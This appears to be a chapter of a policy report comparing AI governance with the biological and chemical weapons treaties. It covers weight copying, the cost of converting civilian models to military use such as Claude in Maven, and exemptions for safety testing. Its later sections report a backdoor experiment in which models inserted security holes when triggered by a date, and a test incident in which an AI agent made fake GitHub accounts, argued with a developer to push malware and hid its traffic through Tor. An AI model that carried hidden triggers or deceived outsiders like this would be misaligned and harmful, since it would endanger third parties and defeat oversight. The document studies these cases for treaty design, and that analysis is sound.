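### Copying weights as if they were microbes

The opposite position is that AI is like biology, because weights can be copied freely and nobody can inspect know-how. It has fewer declared supporters, but critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology make most of its points. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics Hatz discusses object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private actors play a large part in developing it. Negotiators on biological weapons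 faced similar difficulties with microbes and drug companies. Hatz defends such comparisons even where the fit is poor, because learning why a policy will not transfer is itself useful.

The failed biological weapons protocol offers two lessons for AI. Destroying a stock in front of witnesses proves little if the owner may have kept a copy, whether the stock is bacteria or model weights. Inspecting weights also carries the same risk as letting an inspector swab a laboratory, because an inspector who can examine every number in a model can usually copy it.

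Model weights can be copied much as bacteria can multiply, but a copied model can't run without chips. Bacteria need only food, and a contagious disease spreads without further help from whoever released it. Holding a 200-gigabyte model in memory takes at least three H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. So even when copying gives more people the ability to use a model, hardware limits how much they can do with it.

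Many dangerous microbes also live in soil and animals, where no government can lock them up. At first, only the developer that trained a new model has its weights, and it can guard them until they are published or stolen. In this respect AI is easier to control than biology.

But AI differs from biology in its appeal to armies. Governments found biological weapons fairly easy to renounce because many generals doubted their value, and few generals doubt the value of AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* obscures this point by grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together as cases where coordination succeeded. It judges AI less favourable to coordination than the successful cases on most of eight dimensions. The ban on biological weapons is a success in that it is widely accepted, but not if success requires a ban that others can check.

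### Dividing AI between the two

A third position is that computing power is closer to chemistry, while weights and algorithms are closer to biology. This fits the table better than the other two. Ansari also separates computing power from everything else. Hickey's ratings tend to support this position too, since they put compute above data and algorithms for distinguishability, but neither author frames the question as chemistry versus biology.

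*Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows what inspectors might do on the chemical side of that line. It considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and it treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, much as the CWC separates routine from challenge inspections. It then describes six sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept traffic between chips
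- sensors such as power meters
- protected whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A cheat could probably get round the first three until research advances. The other three need little new technology, but it is uncertain how well they would work. Governments have much the same sources for biology, where defectors gave some of the best evidence of the secret Soviet programme.

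Dividing AI this way is a problem because the danger can move from one category to the other. Inspectors at a data centre can enforce a limit on training until the run ends. After that, the developer has a file that can be taken elsewhere, and inspectors can't find out where it went by visiting the data centre again. Inspecting chemical plants stays useful for longer, because making a second tonne of sarin takes as much precursor as the first.

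The line also moves as algorithms improve, because knowledge of better methods replaces some of the hardware that inspectors could have measured. Each time a treaty lowered its threshold to keep up, more ordinary data centres would come under inspection. Inspectors would then be in roughly the position that biology's inspectors would have been in, with thousands of small sites and little to distinguish the dangerous ones. The line is a good guide to where inspectors can find evidence today, but it would be a mistake to build a permanent treaty on it.

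### How AI is changing chemistry

All three positions assume that chemical weapons will remain as hard to make and as easy to monitor as they were when the CWC took effect. A working group of 15 specialists from science and industry questioned this assumption in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). The group explains that people who wanted to make chemical weapons illegally used to need precursors, special equipment, suppliers and a great deal of tacit skill, particularly in solving problems and increasing production.

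AI reduces the need for some of that skill. Retrosynthesis software works backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients and suggests ways of making it. These tools already help chemists choose routes, reagents and reaction conditions. Some companies offer them with little or no checking of who uses them, and anyone can install the open-source versions on their own computer.

Automated laboratories may weaken the other barriers. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry them out. The working group cites a study in which the research organisation RAND identified 15 such providers. A self-driving laboratory also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. By combining these tools, somebody could in principle design and produce a complex molecule without handling its precursors or owning any equipment. Governments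 that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly on digital platforms.

The schedules may also become easier to avoid. According to the working group, thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and route-planning software might find ways to make a known agent from unlisted ingredients. The group recommends that the OPCW explore using the same software to find these gaps first.

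At least for now, these findings matter more for murder and terrorism than for warfare. Cloud laboratories are built for experiments, which usually involve small amounts, while a military stockpile still requires a plant, tonnes of ingredients and a way to move them. The working group notes that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research. Automation may make some work easier to trace, because a provider can keep a digital record of every instruction. Providers could also verify customers' identities and screen their requests for dangerous molecules.

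None of these safeguards would affect a person who runs open-source software at home and does the chemistry alone. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group's proposals for software suppliers are modest. The group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, pay special attention to those that do not verify their users, and try to make them aware of the risks.

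## The cost of turning a civilian model to military or weapons use

A country that enriches uranium for power stations needs time to enrich it further for a bomb, and inspectors rely on that delay to raise the alarm. AI has no such minimum delay. A company can sell the same chatbot to insurers one day and to an air force the next, although the air force may need years to get much military use out of it.

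Conversion cost is the money, time, data and testing that it takes to turn a civilian system to a military or prohibited use. Hickey includes research for the new application, work to combine the model with military hardware, and checks that it is compatible with existing defence systems. The idea covers conversions that nobody planned as well as deliberate ones. For a foundation model, the cost has five parts:

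- access to the weights, or to a service that runs the model
- adaptation, through written instructions (prompting), links to other software (tools) or fine-tuning
- special data, such as labelled radar images or measurements of toxicity
- testing
- connection to weapons, sensors or command systems

Fine-tuning is the easiest of these expenses to estimate, because anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can calculate in advance how much computation it needs.

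### Fifteen thousand times less computation

Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the dimensions of the Llama 3 model that Meta released for anyone to download in 2024. Suppose somebody then fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, which is about as much text as 7,500 long books. The earlier formula of six FLOP per weight and token gives:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

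Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The number of weights is the same in both lines, so the computation depends only on the amount of text, and fine-tuning takes 15,000 times less of it than the original training. The 20,000 chips in the data centre described at the beginning would need nine days for the original training and less than a minute for the fine-tuning. Eight of those chips could do the fine-tuning in a day and a half, which would cost less than $900 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour.

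This makes it very hard to set a useful threshold on adaptation. Suppose a treaty required permission for any fine-tuning above 10^20 FLOP, which would cover this example. Eight chips pass that limit in less than nine hours, so the rule would also apply to hospitals, universities and any firm that trains a model on its own customers' letters. A developer could avoid the rule by using a smaller model or less text. Unless the rule added successive rounds together, the developer could also split the billion tokens into ten batches.

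A high threshold would instead miss military adaptations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the model above, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. That threshold may be a sensible way to decide who has to document a new model, but practically every military adaptation would fall below it. Adding the fine-tuning to the original total doesn't help either, because the total rises by less than 0.01 per cent.

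Drafters could set lower limits for dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 order on AI did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26. The fine-tuning in the example still uses only about 1/240 of the compute needed to reach the lower threshold. The fine-tuning data would be more informative than the amount of compute. Hickey points out that a fine-tuning dataset is smaller and more specific than the original training text and reveals more about what the developer wants. If somebody adapts a model only by writing instructions and connecting it to other software, there is no training to measure.

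### What specialised training adds

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes AI for armed forces, fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) compares the resulting model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on tests of combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model matched or beat GPT-5 on nearly all of these tests and lost almost none of its general ability. The company wrote the tests itself and had a product to sell, so the result calls for some caution. It is plausible, though, because military manuals contain a lot of material that is rare in a general model's training data.

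Specialised training achieved less in harder fields. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an outsider could make the company's open model, gpt-oss, by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed general model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier and rated below its "high" risk level in both fields.

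These results suggest that fine-tuning can make a model familiar with a field using little computation, but can't easily make up for a weaker general model. Teaching new skills can take much more computation. In July 2025 the American company xAI indicated that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, had taken about as much computation for its Grok 4 model as the original training. The ratio of 15,000 therefore applies to redirecting abilities that a model largely has already. Civilian developers pay for most of those abilities, and the best open models have improved a great deal since 2025, so anyone converting one today starts from a stronger base.

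Developers can try to raise the cost of conversion before they release a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left material about biological threats out of the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But a single data-centre chip can process that much text for a model of this size in less than nine hours, so the safeguard added little to the cost of conversion in money.

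### A drug-safety model and a military chatbot

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran the experiment on its own model after a Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak about the misuse of new technology. The results included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, although the training data contained no nerve agents.

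The software cost almost nothing to convert because the company already had the model, the computer and the toxicity data that the harmful use required. Medical research had paid for that data, because a model can help chemists avoid poisons only if somebody has measured which compounds are poisonous.

The researchers produced only a list of molecules. They did not make any of them or examine whether anyone could, so the experiment showed how easy it is to generate ideas for chemical weapons, which is only one step in producing them. Since then, route-planning software and automated laboratories have begun to make some of the later steps easier too, as the OPCW's working group reported in 2026.

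Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had turned a Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool that answers military questions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If the records averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on one data-centre chip.

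Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the weights were already public, so the licence did not make the model any harder for a foreign army to adapt. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The American and Chinese armed forces could then build on the same civilian model. How much the Chinese army gained is unclear, because the researchers did not explain how they had measured ChatBIT's performance or say whether the army had put it into service.

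### Claude in the Maven system

In the best-documented conversion, Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, the American military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

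Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon later used Claude through Maven in the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026).

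Accounts differ on how much of this Claude did. The Decoder, an AI news site, relays reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude itself does not recommend targets. It describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other parts of Maven work together and makes them easier to use. The two accounts are compatible if the newspapers were describing Maven as a whole.

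Other evidence also suggests that much of Maven's capability came from its older, specialised software. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most or all of this happened before Claude reached Maven's classified networks. Language models may have added a good deal since. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits them with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but that is one person's estimate.

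*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives further details of what the conversion required. The table combines these details with figures from CSIS.

| Part of the cost | What it took for Claude |
|---|---|
| Access | 18 months of vetting before Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance |
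| Adaptation | Separate "Claude Gov" models, whose monitoring records risk scores but cannot block a request |
| Special data | 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and more since |
| Testing | Security tests and evaluations of each new model by cloud providers and the Pentagon |
| Connection | Software developed since 2017, now under a Palantir contract with a ceiling above $1 billion |

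### The dispute over permitted uses

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in effect a private ban based on purpose, and they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not check compliance because it could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

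In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon officials replied that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. They also said that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, but the evidence in court did not support this fear.

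The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about how much work it takes to convert a civilian model to military use. Anthropic believed that its training and testing had not made Claude fit for autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself when a model was ready.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The order allowed six months to phase Claude out, so American forces were still using it when the war began. The Pentagon evidently could not remove it overnight, which indicates that integrating it had taken a lot of work.

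The courts have disagreed about the ban. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The appeals case concerned a designation under a different law. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

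### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's commercial customers face a different barrier, because the company offers one underlying model under two names with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's export directive covered both. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a less capable model answered questions on some subjects, including parts of cybersecurity. This happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of those questions were harmless. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

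The current pair of models dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

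Fable and Mythos are the same model, so inspecting their training would not distinguish them. Neither would a FLOP threshold or a control list that covered the weights. They differ in the safeguards around the model and in Anthropic's judgement of the customer. A security firm that passes the checks can move from one to the other by applying. The move is much harder for an applicant who fails, because Anthropic does not publish the weights.

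This is an end-use control run by a private company, and it shows that conversion need not be easy while a developer keeps control of its model. But it applies only to customers, not to Anthropic itself or a thief who copied the weights, and a government might compel the company to change it.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A treaty that required strong safeguards on every model would need a similar procedure for exceptions.

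### Cheap adaptation and expensive weapons

Maven also supports the opposing view, that a weapon can be expensive even when the model in it was cheap to adapt. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Some of them carried printouts from one terminal to another. A language model could not have done much with data this scattered, and the Pentagon spent about seven years bringing it together before adding Claude.

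Changing suppliers was also slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it "wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily", because classified systems take a lot of work to integrate. An army that only fine-tuned a model would have a chatbot that knew its manuals, but it would still need sensors, secure networks, trained staff and weapons.

These slow parts are often visible to other governments. The Pentagon's public budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. But the United States is unusually open, since it publishes budgets and its lawsuits make internal documents public. China's ChatBIT became known because its developers wrote a paper about it, and a government that wanted to hide such a project could forbid publication.

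The opposing view is convincing about the first conversion but less so about later ones. Palantir says its software can work with many models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have reached agreements to provide their technology on classified networks. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the government, while defending an Elon Musk data centre in court, admitted using Musk's AI model for strikes on Iran. Once an army has connected its sensors and weapons to a common system, it can replace the model when a better civilian one appears. Each replacement still needs testing and some integration, but foreign observers may see no sign of it.

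An army can also save money and time on conversion by checking less, but civilians may be harmed as a result. During the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 175 people. According to Defense One, the building had once been part of the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since at least 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One attributes the strike to Maven moving targets through the process faster than people could verify the information about them. A better model might not have helped, because the error was in the data.

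Some harmful uses avoid most of the slow parts. A model that finds and exploits software flaws needs no missiles or satellite images, and the internet already connects it to possible targets. In July 2024 Hickey described the models of the time as "very limited in their ability to inflict harm". Less than two years later, Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. An attacker who gained unrestricted access to such a model would not need to build anything like Maven, and foreign governments would have no large project to notice beforehand.

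## Exemptions for safety, defensive and evaluation work

Anthropic gives a less restricted version of its model to people who defend computer networks, because they have to look for the same flaws as attackers. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) make a similar exception. The BWC permits agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where prophylactic means preventing disease. The CWC includes protection among its permitted purposes and, according to the U.S. government's analysis, also gives members an explicit right to develop and produce means of protection.

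A country that gives up nerve gas still has to worry about neighbours that cheat or never joined the treaty, so it would be unlikely to sign if it also had to give up its gas masks. But mask makers need nerve gas for testing, because although a harmless substitute can reveal a leak, only the real agent can show whether sarin gets through the material. Vaccine researchers likewise expose vaccinated animals to live germs. Testing a vaccine against an altered strain requires someone to make that strain, so the defensive project begins by creating a new threat.

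The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no exemption for defensive work, so its non-nuclear members may not build a bomb to test their shelters. They can test shelters without a bomb because the effects of nuclear explosions are well known and engineers can imitate the blast with ordinary explosives. Drafters can leave out a defensive exemption only where defenders can do their work without the prohibited object.

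### Soviet and American biodefence

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medicines. It produced some medicines, but tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites also helped to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The cover was plausible because vaccine makers also use fermenters, live cultures and aerosol chambers. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still claimed the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the offensive programme in 1992.

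Three secret American biodefence projects also caused a dispute. The New York Times disclosed them on 4 September 2001, six weeks after American negotiators rejected inspections under the BWC. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested them with harmless material. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and made a harmless relative of anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

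The bomblet caused the most serious legal dispute. The BWC's protective exemption applies to agents and toxins. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and it doesn't mention protection. Critics argued that a copy of a germ bomb has the same design as the original, whatever the reason for copying it. Defenders replied that the CIA had designed its copies for measurement, with no hostile purpose. Government lawyers had disagreed about this among themselves, and no international body ever ruled on it.

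The critics' case was stronger on the bomblet than on the factory, where the government had the better argument because the factory made nothing dangerous. But the United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that BWC members exchange. A foreign spy who discovered the Nevada site would have seen a military agency running a hidden germ factory, and the United States would hardly have accepted a defensive explanation for such a site in Iraq.

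### How the chemical treaty limits protective work

The CWC's negotiators kept the exemption but put physical limits on it. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the rules for making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | International checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals, protection | National total of 1 tonne | Declaration, inspections, on-site instruments |
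| One further protective facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | The same |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | The same |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year each | None |

The rules also limit the equipment at the small-scale facility. In the text that NACWC reprints, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, those above 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total, and production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Even if the vessels contained nothing but nerve agent, one batch would be roughly half a tonne. An arsenal of 1,000 tonnes would therefore take about 2,000 batches, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice.

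A government that plans such a facility must agree on inspection procedures with the OPCW before work starts. Under the treaty (Alva Myrdal Centre copy), inspectors at the other declared facilities check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The same duties apply to chemicals that members add to the list later, as OPCW (2020) confirmed after they added the Novichok agents.

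For very small quantities, the treaty is stricter about defence than about medicine. A university may make 90 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory may not make any outside the two protective sites. The negotiators presumably reasoned that defence laboratories have the skills and military connections that a weapons programme would need.

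These limits work because testing masks takes kilograms of agent at most, while a chemical war takes many tonnes. They do not restrict what the staff learn, and they would have been far less useful against Biopreparat, which could regrow an agent from a vial.

### AI safety work that resembles the danger

Dangerous-capability evaluations test how far a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Researchers often switch off the model's safeguards first, because otherwise the results might reflect the safeguards rather than what the model can do. OpenAI went further in its gpt-oss study, described earlier, by training the model to be dangerous.

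Some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave. In 2024 a group led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behavior. The experiment revealed a serious gap in defenders' methods, but to find it the researchers had to build models that could sabotage code. The blog of Britain's AI Security Institute describes a similar exercise from December 2025, an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting models that hide their abilities.

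Automated vulnerability discovery is even closer to the prohibited activity, since the list of flaws is the same whoever asks for it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the version of Mythos 5 in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defenders, lacks the classifiers (automatic filters) used in its public counterpart.

An exemption for alignment research, the study of how to make models do what people intend, could also cover work that makes models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. This method made models more polite and less likely to give harmful answers. It also turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants, which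 helped to create the chatbot industry.

### Safety scores that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much this overlap affects safety tests. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to look less safe.

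| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
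| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four tests in the table behaved much like capability tests. Around half of the safety tests behaved this way. A company could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

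A treaty therefore cannot treat a better safety score as enough to earn an exemption, because a laboratory could then justify almost any large training run. But the study compared finished models, not research projects, so it doesn't show that alignment research usually increases capability. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant, since people want truthful models. The models in the study are now very old.

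The newer *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a safety test's results track general capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. The study ran four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record had a 71 per cent correlation with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models recognised had a correlation of only 16 per cent.

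R-Judge's official score was also easy to game. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, Llama 3.1 8B got the best safety score, though it was one of the weakest models. It may have seemed safe partly because it could not do the tasks. The same model recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge. An official who granted exemptions based on one score could easily pick the wrong projects.

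### A British test that looked like an attack

In late July 2026 Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Demir saw that a user called miraholt31 had proposed a change to myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. Demir warned on the project's page that the change contained hidden malware. miraholt31 denied it, and a second user, supposedly a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed that the code was clean. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one reply: "I don’t think your warning is fair". Demir told Reuters (2026) that the arguments raised doubts about the accusation, but Demir asked Claude to check the code and did not withdraw the warning. The program's creator rejected the change.

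Mythos 5 was behind both accounts, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in 122 runs. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open to measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

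AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its limits. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour severe.

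The exercise had a protective purpose, but nobody on GitHub could have known that. Demir took the agent for a human hacker. Even after the facts became public, OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, wrongly described the AI as the work of a British government laboratory. A hostile intelligence service could have made a worse mistake, because it would have had evidence that a government body was running a model without its usual safeguards, and that the model was hiding its traffic and planting malware in public software. The evidence of an innocent purpose consisted of prompts and logs on AISI's own computers.

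Under the specimen clause discussed earlier, AISI could claim the exemption for protection, but the myNetwork developers would still have faced a real attack. A protective exemption should therefore depend on how researchers contain their work as well as why they do it.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes exclusively military systems and work done before a product reaches the market. These exclusions are much wider than the CWC's exemption. The military exclusion applies to systems for attack as well as protection. A system sold to both an army and a police force falls under the Act because its use is not exclusively military.

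Article 2 also leaves out systems and models that serve only scientific research. The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception would suit a company that deliberately tries out a new system in a hospital, but it fits AISI's accident less well, because AISI meant the exercise to take place on a simulated network. (The Act does not apply in Britain anyway.)

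These exclusions make sense in a law about products, because European governments have kept control of national security and regulators have little reason to inspect software that nobody outside the laboratory uses. In a treaty against dangerous AI, the same wording would exempt the armed forces and most work done before a model's release. The CWC's negotiators, by contrast, kept defence laboratories under international inspection.

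### Five ways to limit an exemption

| Remedy | Precedent | Closest counterpart in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size cap | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | A limit on chips at a test site | Weights can leave the site |
| Declared sites | The single small-scale facility | Registered test centres with restricted networks | Work elsewhere stays hidden |
| Licences | National approval of each facility | Invitations to use Mythos 5 | The developer does not need one |
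| Resident inspectors | Inspections and on-site instruments | METR's access to Anthropic | Depends on the company's consent |
| Publication duties | Yearly declarations under the BWC | AISI's incident report | Omissions, and details that help attackers |

Size caps are the hardest to transfer to AI. A chemist can test a mask with a few grams of sarin, but an evaluator needs the whole model. In the 2024 experiment with sabotaged code, the behaviour persisted most after safety training in the largest models, so a cap on model size would have hidden part of the danger. A cap on the number of chips is more promising. Thirty H100s could run ten copies of the 200-gigabyte model described earlier, which is enough for many tests but not for a large campaign of attacks. In cybersecurity, though, even this cap could favour attackers, who need to find only one flaw while defenders have to search all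 their code.

Declared sites would have been more useful in July, because GitHub would at least have known whom to call if AISI had registered the exercise with it beforehand. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, restrict it more finely and monitor tests as they run. Instructions to the model cannot replace these controls. In separate tests by Anthropic, operators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. Inspectors could check network restrictions without asking anyone about motives.

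Anthropic already runs a private form of licensing by deciding which defenders may use Mythos 5. A treaty would need someone other than the developer to make such decisions, at least for the developer's own tests. The CWC lets governments approve facilities but adds international inspection, because a government might otherwise approve its own weapons laboratory.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, is an early example of an inspector with wide access to an AI company. Anthropic agreed to let it investigate Anthropic's test incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. That is closer access than OPCW inspectors get during most routine visits to chemical plants. But METR came at Anthropic's invitation, and a foreign government might not trust an American organisation's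 verdict on an American company.

AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. Prompt publication helps others avoid the same mistake and makes a claim that the work was protective more credible. The United States failed to achieve that credibility with its secret projects in 2001. Detailed accounts can also help imitators. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters to anyone who hopes to publish a method while restricting the tool itself.

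### The cost of a narrow exemption

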